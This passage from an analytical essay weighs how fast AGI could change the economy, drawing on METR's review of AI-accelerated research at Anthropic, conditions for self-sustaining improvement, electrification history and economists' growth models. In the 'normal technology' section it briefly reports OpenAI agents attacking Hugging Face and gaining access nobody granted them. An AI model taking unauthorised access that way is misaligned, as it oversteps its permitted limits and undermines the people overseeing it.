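METR's assessment of November 2026 is the best outside evidence on the size of the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training records, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

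The roughly twofold jump that Hanson mentions is in the growth rate of benchmark scores. METR relied on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered other evidence and judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

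Other estimates vary with the models and the method. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) include Anthropic's earlier figures, and Lorica gives the results of METR's alternative analyses.

| Estimate | Rate of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | at least 1.5 times |
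| Anthropic, system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, Anthropic's index with newer unreleased models | 1.9 times |
| METR, range across ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |

The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 comes from models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express reports that it finished training three of them between July and October. Zvi concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace. This helps explain why Epoch's public index shows no comparable acceleration over the past year. The lower figure of 1.4 would make sense if Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and METR lists an unusually low early growth rate as one reason its estimate may be too high.

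### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, if progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR thinks other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025.

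One such cause is a new kind of model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A better training method can raise the pace for a while without any feedback loop. In Overcoming Bias, Hanson lists other interpretations of METR's result, including a one-time jump, developers training towards the metrics, and a shift of computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts. METR's finding about training compute doesn't by itself rule out that shift, because a company can change how it uses computing power without buying it any faster. But METR saw figures for each kind of training, so it could have noticed such a shift.

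Outsiders can't check how well METR dealt with these possibilities. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the details could show others how to go faster. METR says that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and its team members did not fully agree among themselves. However, the team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed.

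Staff surveys report large productivity gains, but they are weak evidence. In informal Slack polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR called the polls very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains can differ from the company's overall gain. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had made similar criticisms of a staff survey, citing its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

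The factor of two matters particularly to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules it wrote for itself, uses that factor in a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets the threshold when both overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and automation is a plausible cause.

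In August Anthropic publicly denied that AI was speeding up its research by a factor of two. It was less certain in the private version of the same report, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In the filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's intervals are too wide to distinguish 1.9 from 2.1, so we learn more from the disagreement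 about what Anthropic disclosed than about how fast its research is going.

### The condition for a loop that sustains itself

AI could double the pace of research once without speeding it up any further. The acceleration can sustain itself only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the quantity that feeds back into research.

In the simplest version, let *S* be all the research effort that has gone into AI so far and *X* the amount of research that AI systems can supply. Suppose *X* grows in proportion to *S* raised to a power *r*. If AI does practically all the research, *S* grows at a speed proportional to *X*, which gives

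$$X \propto S^{\,r} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} \propto S^{\,r-1}$$

The growth rate of *S* rises over time if *r* is above 1 and falls if *r* is below 1. Each doubling takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, the next takes six months, the one after that takes three, and all the doublings after the first take a year in total. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. *r* falls mainly because researchers find the easy improvements first. For example, they can remove duplicated text from the training data only once.

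Tadepalli objects to using a single quantity for research. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace the best AI researcher in the world, or that enough copies of a weak model could replace a strong one. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the research it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything up. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks. Both therefore have to improve fast enough, which he expresses as two ratios that must each exceed 1:

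$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R} \approx \frac{0.92}{0.86} \approx 1.07, \qquad r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R} \approx 3.45$$

The *g* terms are continuous yearly growth rates. Efficiency (*g_ν*) grows about 2.5-fold a year and research labour (*g_R*), which Tadepalli measures by laboratory staff, grows about 2.4-fold. The capability ratio uses the growth of METR's time horizon (*g_h*) and the share of that growth that comes from better software (*s*, 46%). *k* describes how quickly the amount of research work falls as tasks get longer. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one research task makes up for less of another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. With his value of *k*, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do.

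Tadepalli then varied all six inputs over the range of published estimates. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulated cases. He warns against treating this as a probability, since the data are noisy and come from past AI development. His firmer result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because it had the lower ratio in 80% of cases. Estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the loop sustains itself.

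How far *r* exceeds 1 matters as much as whether it does, because a value only slightly above 1 would not produce anything like an explosion for quite a while. With *r* at 1.07, each doubling takes about 95% as long as the last. If the first took a year, ten doublings would take about eight years instead of ten.

The capability ratio of 3.45 also depends on generous assumptions. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones, whereas GPT-5 consistently failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon. He estimates the spread of task lengths from 96 tasks in METR's test rather than from a record of researchers' daily work. If a small set of short tasks requires judgement that models lack, people could remain a bottleneck even after time horizons reach months. The rejected papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues are at least consistent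 with this possibility.

In the paper behind a July 2026 METR post called *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish capability from efficiency and ask whether the feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. By Tadepalli's account, they concentrate on measuring how much one quantity changes overall when another does. He derives those responses from assumptions about individual tasks, which lets him make better use of historical data but adds more places where the model could be wrong. He also discusses a model in which Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare research to picking apples, where AI can reach every apple up to a certain height. This model represents capability well, but it assumes AI labour is abundant and so leaves out what Tadepalli considers the likelier obstacle.

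### Computing power and experiments

Tadepalli counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers. Laboratories also need computing power to train new models and test ideas, and a shortage for either purpose could stop the loop even if both of his ratios were well above 1.

Cotra shows how much these other needs dilute the effect of faster researchers. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better software. If software provided half of the earlier progress and the growth of training compute has not changed, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If software provided two thirds, it has to improve two and a half times as fast. Software progress in turn needs both labour and experiments. Cotra uses a simple formula in which the two matter equally:

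$$\text{software progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

If computing power for experiments stays the same, a threefold gain in software progress requires a ninefold gain in labour. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up AI caused, Cotra estimates the required gain at roughly four to nine times. She raises this to perhaps ten times because faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner. She finds it striking that Anthropic's staff report a gain of about 12 times.

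The same calculation can be a reason to doubt the twofold estimate, because a tenfold gain in labour is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic's staff told METR, that research still advances mainly through AI assistance rather than work AI does alone. The agreement with the polls is weak support, given METR's doubts about them. At the low end of METR's range, the required gain is much smaller. If total progress is 1.3 times as fast as before and software provided half of the earlier progress, software has to improve 1.6 times as fast, which takes about 2.6 times as much labour in Cotra's formula.

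The formula also implies that adding AI labour alone would bring strongly diminishing gains. A hundred times more labour, with no extra computing power for experiments, would make software progress only ten times faster. If labour can't replace experiments at all, extra labour would add nothing once experiments became the bottleneck. Tadepalli notes that estimates of how easily one can substitute for the other range from not at all to quite easily. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in experiments, training compute, data or algorithms over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it is not confident in that conclusion.

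Tadepalli's definition concerns whether AI progress would accelerate with a fixed amount of computing power and a fixed human staff, but AI companies keep adding both. Even a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could therefore bring AGI forward by years, as long as the companies can keep paying for the expansion.

### From faster research to wider abilities

Simple extrapolations of the acceleration give very early dates. Cotra calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the speed-up compounds, though she calls this extrapolation naive. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extended Anthropic's automation index and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The index covered only six months, and its early gains may have come from the categories that were easiest to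 automate.

The benchmark evidence also concerns well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure how the acceleration affects broader, vaguer ones. It says AECI could exaggerate progress by concentrating on tasks with checkable answers, but could also understate it, because the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world impact. McCandlish says METR itself concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

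Automating those contributions would also bear most directly on Hanson's argument about breadth, because choosing which problem to work on, or recognising that a tidy result is wrong, is useful in far more jobs than proving theorems. If AI research comes to run without people because models have learned to do these things well, it becomes harder to believe that their abilities will stay confined to mathematics and code. If the speed-up continues to come from faster programming under human direction, Hanson could be right about the wider economy even though METR is right about Anthropic.

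## Lessons from earlier technologies and the argument for slow diffusion

No economy has yet reorganised around AGI, so estimates of how long that would take rely on earlier general-purpose technologies, which most sectors use and which lead to further inventions in those sectors. The most common example is the adoption of electric motors in American factories, where about forty years passed between the first power stations and large productivity gains.

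### Electric motors in steam-age factories

The economic historian Paul David made the example of electrification famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer*. David (1990) reported that in 1899, twenty years after Edison's lamp, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machinery. Both shares reached half in the 1920s, according to *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023).

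*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how steam-powered factories distributed power. One large engine turned iron shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of every floor, and leather belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

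At first manufacturers replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1890s some began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, so they could switch off a department that had no work. The final arrangement, unit drive, put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts. Engineers were already arguing about it in 1895, but it became the usual choice only in the 1920s.

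Replacing the engine saved little, because energy usually accounted for only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a product. Group drive typically saved 20 to 25% of the coal, so even at the top of both ranges it cut total costs by less than 1%. The large gains came once the shafts were gone and manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work, run overhead cranes where the belts had been, and extend the building without rehanging shafts. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

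Devine's figures for all American manufacturing show how late the gains came. The two productivity columns are indexed to 1879 = 100.

| Year | Electric share of drive capacity | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | about 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1909 and 1919 the electric share doubled, but output per hour rose by only 12%. Over the next ten years output per hour rose by 72%, and output per unit of capital, which had been falling for four decades, began to recover. The economist John Kendrick estimated that total factor productivity (TFP) grew by about 76% in manufacturing during the 1920s and by 22% in the private economy as a whole. Nobody collected statistics on how many factories had unit drive, so Devine infers the timing from textbooks, engineers' debates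 and the design of machine tools. American industry also changed in other ways after the First World War, so unit drive probably explains only part of the jump in productivity.

David's main explanation for the delay was that the old factories still worked, and replacing them before they wore out was not profitable. When firms did build new ones, somebody had to work out the details for each kind of plant, and it took years for enough architects and engineers to gain experience doing this. Devine adds that toolmakers kept designing machines to run on belts, and that utilities became the main suppliers of factory power only in the 1910s. Some utilities tried to speed up the change, and Detroit Edison announced in 1905 that it would lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering and installation for free. Yet in 1962, one shoe factory in Maine was still using electric motors to turn its old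 line shafts.

### Computers, the Solow paradox and the J-curve

The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". David replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of dynamos. Economists call this puzzle the Solow paradox. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that growth in American total factor productivity did slow, from about 1.4% a year between 1890 and 1966 to 0.04% a year between 1966 and 1989.

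Economists suggested that the statistics might be missing the improvement, that enthusiasts might have oversold computers, or that the gains might be real but depend on a long and expensive reorganisation. David preferred the last explanation. Daniel Sichel argued instead that computers and software were still too small a part of the capital stock to matter much. He estimated that they added about a quarter of a percentage point to yearly growth between 1987 and 1993.

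Productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, and David seemed to have been right. But it slowed again in the mid-2000s, when firms were still finding new uses for computers. The history of computing is therefore good evidence that gains come late, but weaker evidence that they will be large and lasting. David warned that gains were not guaranteed, because firms can spend years reorganising in ways that turn out not to work.

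Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned the reorganisation story into a model called the productivity J-curve. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology also have to invest in retraining, new processes and new business models. National accounts record most of this as an ordinary cost, although it creates something of lasting value. Measured productivity therefore looks too low while firms are making these investments and too high once the investments pay off. A simplified version of the accounting is

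$$g_{\text{measured}} \approx g_A - \theta\,(g_I - g_Y) + \gamma\,(g_U - g_K)$$

Here *g_A* is true TFP growth, and *θ* is unrecorded investment as a share of output. *g_I* and *g_Y* are the growth rates of that investment and of recorded output. *U* is the accumulated stock of unrecorded investment, *γ* is the share of income it earns, and *K* is recorded capital. Suppose unrecorded investment equals 2% of output and grows by 30% a year while output grows by 2%. While the accumulated stock is still negligible, the accounts understate TFP growth by about 0.56 percentage points a year, which is a large error because TFP often grows by only about 1% a year.

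After correcting for unrecorded investment tied to software and computer hardware, the three economists estimated that the level of American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. The J-curve gives people who expect a boom from AI a respectable reason not to worry about weak productivity figures. It also makes those figures less informative, because an oversold technology would produce weak figures too. To tell the two cases apart, one has to check whether firms are retraining staff and redesigning their work.

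Longer records show similar delays. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over almost two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies. The average includes many poor countries, so it does not predict how long an American bank would take to adopt a new technology. It also measures only when a technology arrived, not how much it was used. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that new technologies now reach poor countries much sooner than they used to, but that the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries use them has widened. This suggests that a technology can reach a country quickly and still spread slowly and incompletely within it.

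### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They argue that invention, application and adoption each have their own speed limits. In slides for a later talk, Narayanan divides adoption into early use and adaptation, and uses programming as an example.

| Stage | Example from programming | Where progress shows up | What slows it down |
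|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | language models | benchmarks | researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editors | studies of how much users gain | models that are capable but unreliable |
| Early adoption | individuals making simple apps | surveys | learning to use the tools, safety |
| Adaptation | software made for each user | economic indicators | organisations, laws and norms |

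They think the last stage takes decades and that better models do little to shorten it. Narayanan said in July 2026 that it had not really started even in software. *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in the pair's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, concludes from this that an announcement of AGI would neither prove success nor have immediate effects, as the explosion of the first atomic bomb did. People could tell whether a system had transformed the economy only in retrospect, after its users had put in years of work.

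This is the most developed argument for Altman's original claim that AGI will matter little when it arrives. But the slow effects Narayanan and Kapoor expect could still add up to a great deal. They point out that yearly growth averaged below 3% even in the Industrial Revolution, which was remarkable because growth continued for decades.

Much of their case concerns reliability. An agent with 70% accuracy may succeed every time on 70% of tasks, or it may fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task. An employer could automate work with the first agent but not the second, though most benchmarks give both the same score. Narayanan's team measured consistency, robustness to small changes, ability to recognize mistakes and the harm done by failures in models that three leading companies released over roughly two years. Accuracy rose sharply in that period, but reliability improved by only five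 or ten percentage points.

Reliability matters most where mistakes are dangerous. Prospect mentions two of the pair's examples: hospital software for predicting sepsis, which often fails in real use, and self-driving cars, which must handle many unusual situations. A 2021 outside evaluation of one widely used American sepsis tool found that it missed about two thirds of cases. Caution about such mistakes also slows invention, because developers of self-driving cars could learn about rare situations only by putting cars on real roads, a few at a time.

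*AGI is not a milestone* also distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what its surroundings allow it to do. A model that understands a company's finances perfectly but can only draft payments for a person to approve is capable without being powerful. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that people inevitably lose control once AI reaches some level of ability. Their argument depends on the restrictions holding, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face gained access that nobody had given them. The incident provides little evidence about how fast AI will change the economy, but it is evidence against assuming that an AI system has only the power people grant it.

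### The exception for a discontinuity

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their framework would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves, because many limits on what AI can achieve are external. A model can redesign its own software, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, which Narayanan says often take 10 to 15 years.

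In his 2026 keynote he made an exception for a discontinuity, but it is narrower than it sounds, because he also argued that self-improvement would not automatically lead to superintelligence or an economic transformation. For the exception to apply, the abilities of a self-improving model would also have to get around the slow stages that come after invention.

In November 2025, Asterisk magazine published a joint essay by Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people behind the AI 2027 scenario. The two sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until what they called strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. They still disagreed, mainly about when strong AGI will arrive. The argument for slow diffusion therefore applies far better to a system that meets only a loose definition of AGI than to one that can do everything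 a person can.

### Legal services

The most detailed application of the framework is to American law. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) distinguish the output of legal work, such as contracts and briefs, from the outcomes clients want, such as a settled dispute. They accept that AI can make the output much cheaper, but argue that outcomes may stay expensive because of regulation, the adversarial system and the need for human decisions.

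Most American states make it illegal to give legal advice on a particular case without a licence. American creditors filed about 4 million debt-collection lawsuits in 2013, up from 1.7 million in 1993, and more than 70% of defendants lose because they never respond. New York offers them a form with boxes to tick, but one of the defences it lists is "laches", which is based on unreasonable delay. When the non-profit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people fill in the form, it asked a court to protect it from prosecution. It won, but lost the protection on appeal. It is unclear how these rules apply to a chatbot, so a charity that offers one for debt cases risks prosecution too.

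If regulators removed that barrier, the adversarial system would remain. The value of a lawyer's work often depends on whether it is better than the other side's, so when both sides become more productive, each may have to do more work. Curl and colleagues cite discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial. Digital search made documents easier to go through, but digital storage meant there were far more of them, and each side could drive up the other's costs by requesting or handing over too much. According to one association of defence lawyers, the two sides exchanged more than a thousand pages for every page shown at trial. Large companies' average litigation costs in major cases rose from $66 million a year in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Merger and acquisition agreements grew from 35 pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016.

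These figures are consistent with the arms-race explanation but don't prove it. Curl and colleagues concede that the evidence on discovery is too limited to show what digitisation caused, and longer contracts may be better ones. Their mechanism also doesn't apply to uncontested work such as estate planning. I would be wrong to assume a stalemate even in debt collection.

The creditors have already automated their side, so a defendant who responds competently instead of staying silent gains a great deal before any arms race begins.

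The last limit is how much time judges and clients have. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel roughly estimates that AI will multiply the volume of litigation by two to five. He calculates that moving all civil legal aid funding to the federal courts would raise their capacity by at most 30%. Courts could let AI decide cases, but Curl and colleagues oppose this on legal, technical and moral grounds. They acknowledge that their wish to keep people involved is a value judgement rather than a finding.

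Legal services in Utah and Arizona show how much diffusion depends on institutions. Both states relaxed their rules on who may own a law firm or offer legal services, and firms in both had access to the same AI models. Arizona's supreme court kept the reform despite lobbying by lawyers, and the number of authorised providers rose from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah's court tightened the requirements, and the number there fell from 39 to 11 over the same period.

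### Cowen's slow sectors

The economist Tyler Cowen extends this kind of argument to the whole economy. In a keynote, he said that "human bottlenecks" would limit AI to raising yearly growth from about 2% to about 2.5%, according to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). He has long pointed to government, education and health care as large sectors that change slowly. If AI makes everything else cheaper, these sectors take up a larger share of spending, and their slowness holds back overall growth more. Economists have formally modeled this effect.

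Cowen accepts both halves of Altman's claim more clearly than most. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, he said that he knew AGI when he saw it and had now seen it. Even the extra half a percentage point of annual growth he predicts would make the economy about 10% larger after twenty years than it would otherwise have been. He also expects AI to change jobs and social status radically, and considers it the best hope for stabilising public debt. But his growth estimate is a judgement about institutions, and nobody can check it against history, because no earlier technology could do most office work.

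### AGI as a remote worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AGI would take the form of a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company's chat channels and uses its software as a new colleague would. He argued that companies would therefore not have to install it as they install machines. He thought firms might still be struggling to integrate earlier models when it appeared, and that the economic effect would then come rather suddenly.

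Dwarkesh Patel made a related point in late 2025, when he dismissed slow diffusion as an excuse for what the models can't do. Companies hire people all the time, he argued, and an AI as able as a person should be easier to take on because it could read all the company's files in minutes and share what it learned with its copies. If he is right, slow adoption today shows that current models are not AGI and is little evidence of how fast AGI would spread. Narayanan's findings on reliability partly support him. Narayanan suspects that people who have little success with AI at work may know something about its limits that the industry doesn't. Those limits could disappear as the models improve.

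Narayanan replies that factory owners also hoped for a drop-in replacement, and it failed. Devine's figures suggest that replacing the steam engine did work but saved little, because driving the machinery accounted for less than a tenth of a factory's costs. Labour, by contrast, receives about two thirds of income in many rich economies. If 40% of a firm's costs were wages for work that AI could take over completely at half the cost, its total costs would fall by a fifth without any reorganisation.

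The comparison with electricity therefore fails if AI can do whole jobs, but it works much better if AI can do only some of the tasks in them. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build, checking it, and being accountable for it. If AI speeds up only the coding, a firm faces the same problem factory owners did, because the gains depend on reorganizing the rest of the work.

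AI also doesn't have to wait for new infrastructure to reach its users. Factories needed power stations, cables, motors and eventually new buildings, whereas a developer can send a new model to every connected office on the day it is released. Developers still need data centres, but their customers mostly don't. AI can also do some of the integration work, such as connecting old software systems or writing down procedures. The shortage of experienced engineers that David described would be far less serious if one AI system could learn the job and developers could then copy it, though today's models are poor at learning on the job. But managers have to resolve some organisational problems themselves. A reader of Narayanan's talk who works with large companies commented that automating one task often exposes unclear responsibilities and conflicting incentives elsewhere.

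Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor often accept much of their account of diffusion. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that benchmarks can mislead and that institutions change slowly, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to play down AI's impact. They answer that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that they deliberately make a weak claim about cause and effect, which many readers already accept. The reply is fair, but a weaker claim gives less support to a forecast that diffusion will take decades.

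In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the writer Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project objected that doctors and other professionals were already using chatbots in high-stakes work, without waiting for their institutions. This is a good argument against the idea that safety concerns keep AI out of such work, but a weaker one about productivity, because consulting a chatbot between patients does not change how a hospital runs.

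New firms might avoid the problem of changing old ones. Devine found that few manufacturers would scrap equipment that still worked, and that electric utilities had more success with firms that were building new plants. A new software company can organise itself around AI from the start, and it doesn't need a factory. If such companies can undercut established ones, AI could spread through competition much faster than managers could reorganise existing offices. In law, medicine and schooling, however, new firms usually need a licence, and even if an AI lawyer were as good as any human one, its cases would still have to wait for a judge to hear them.

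## What economic models predict

Economists use models to estimate how much a bottleneck, such as a shortage of judges, would hold back a whole economy. Their results range from output about 1% higher after ten years to growth of 30% a year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of this gap to the modellers' assumptions. AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't, and the low estimates consider only what recent models such as GPT-4 can do. A low estimate and a high estimate can therefore both be right about the systems they describe.

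### Acemoglu's estimate for current AI

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who shared the Nobel prize in 2024. Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result about how savings in one part of an economy add up. If cleaning accounts for 2% of all spending and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce the same things with 0.2% fewer resources. For AI, the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is roughly

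$$\frac{\Delta A}{A} \approx \text{share of tasks affected} \times \text{average cost saving} = 0.046 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

or 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu took the inputs from other researchers' studies:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Work that AI could affect, as a share of the American economy | 19.9% | ratings of which tasks language models could speed up |
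| Part of that work that firms could profitably automate within ten years | 23% | a cost study of computer vision |
| Tasks affected within ten years | 4.6% | 19.9% × 23% |
| Saving in labour costs on an affected task | 27% | average of experiments on writing and customer support |
| Labour's share of the cost of those tasks | 53.5% | industry accounts |
| Saving in total costs | 14.4% | 27% × 53.5% |

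Output rises somewhat more than TFP, because firms buy more equipment when it becomes more productive. In the production model from the first section, if hours stay flat and capital grows as fast as output, output grows by *g_A*/(1 − *α*). With capital's share at a third, output grows by 1% over the decade. Acemoglu gives a range of 1% to 1.5% (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*).

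The estimate is low mainly because AI affects a small share of tasks. Even if AI did the affected 4.6% of tasks at no cost, the formula would give a gain of only 4.6%. If firms automated the full 19.9% of tasks in ten years, TFP would rise by 2.9%, or by 10% if they also halved their costs on those tasks. The 10% gain would add nearly one percentage point to yearly growth over the decade, which would be remarkable for a rich country but far from explosive. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same formula with newer studies and a wider range of occupations, so its estimate differs from Acemoglu's only because the inputs differ.

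Some of those inputs are uncertain. The 23% may be too low for language models, because a computer vision system often needs its own cameras, data and training for each use, whereas one language model can serve thousands of offices. But Acemoglu thinks the 27% saving is too high, because the experiments behind it gave people easy, well-defined tasks. He expects smaller savings where the context is complicated and a good result is hard to define. Allowing for harder tasks reduces his TFP estimate to a little over 0.5%. He gave Lichtenberg a figure of 0.55% in June 2026.

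The formula also covers only cost savings on tasks that people already do. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that this leaves out the most important ways AI could affect growth, above all research. It argues that productivity growth might double if more fields could make advances by using large amounts of computing power. This is a fair criticism of any claim that 0.66% covers all of AI's effects, since a new drug is worth far more than the laboratory hours AI saved in finding it. However, the suggested doubling is speculative too, and omitting research matters less over ten years than over thirty because drug trials take so long.

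In an essay published in 2026, Acemoglu kept his forecast. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, cited it when he introduced the first issue of his company's magazine, The Humanist Review, according to Rediff's *AI may replace only 5% of human work over next decade*. Inc. Russia, which gives the fullest account of the reasoning, reports that Acemoglu expects AI to be able, by the end of the 2020s, to automate simple office and cognitive tasks, which make up about 20% of the work in the American economy. Judging from the spread of electricity and computers, he thinks firms will automate about a quarter of that work within ten years, which again gives 5%. He calls the figure "no more than a guesstimate", Business Today reports.

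Acemoglu concedes that AI models have improved faster than he expected. He stands by his forecast because there are still few applications that firms can easily adopt and that change how they produce things. This is consistent, since the quarter in his calculation now depends on how fast firms change rather than on what AI models can do. But the estimate would fail if firms could use a system without waiting for applications, as Aschenbrenner expects of his drop-in remote worker.

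Acemoglu agrees that such a system would change the result. He told Lichtenberg that huge productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", and he doubts that it is near. His estimate therefore supports the claim that AI short of AGI will add little to output for about a decade, not the claim that AGI would matter little.

### Weak links

A weak link is a task that production cannot do without and that stays slow or costly. Free architectural drawings do not produce many more houses if the number of bricklayers stays the same. How much this matters depends on *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If it is below 1, each task is hard to replace with more of the others. A common way of modelling this is

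$$Y = \left[(1-s)\,x_h^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + s\,x_a^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here *s* is the share of spending that initially goes to the tasks AI automates, *x_a* is the amount of those tasks that gets done, and *x_h* is the amount of the tasks people still do. Both amounts start at 1, and so does output, *Y*. With an elasticity of 0.5, the equation becomes

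$$\frac{1}{Y} = \frac{1-s}{x_h} + \frac{s}{x_a}$$

If AI supplies an unlimited amount of the automated tasks, the last term vanishes. With everything else unchanged, output rises to 1/(1 − *s*).

People who did the automated tasks can then move to the remaining ones. If labour is the only input, the number of workers on each remaining task also rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), which squares the gain.

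| Share of tasks automated | Output if other inputs stay fixed | Output if the freed workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| one third | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |

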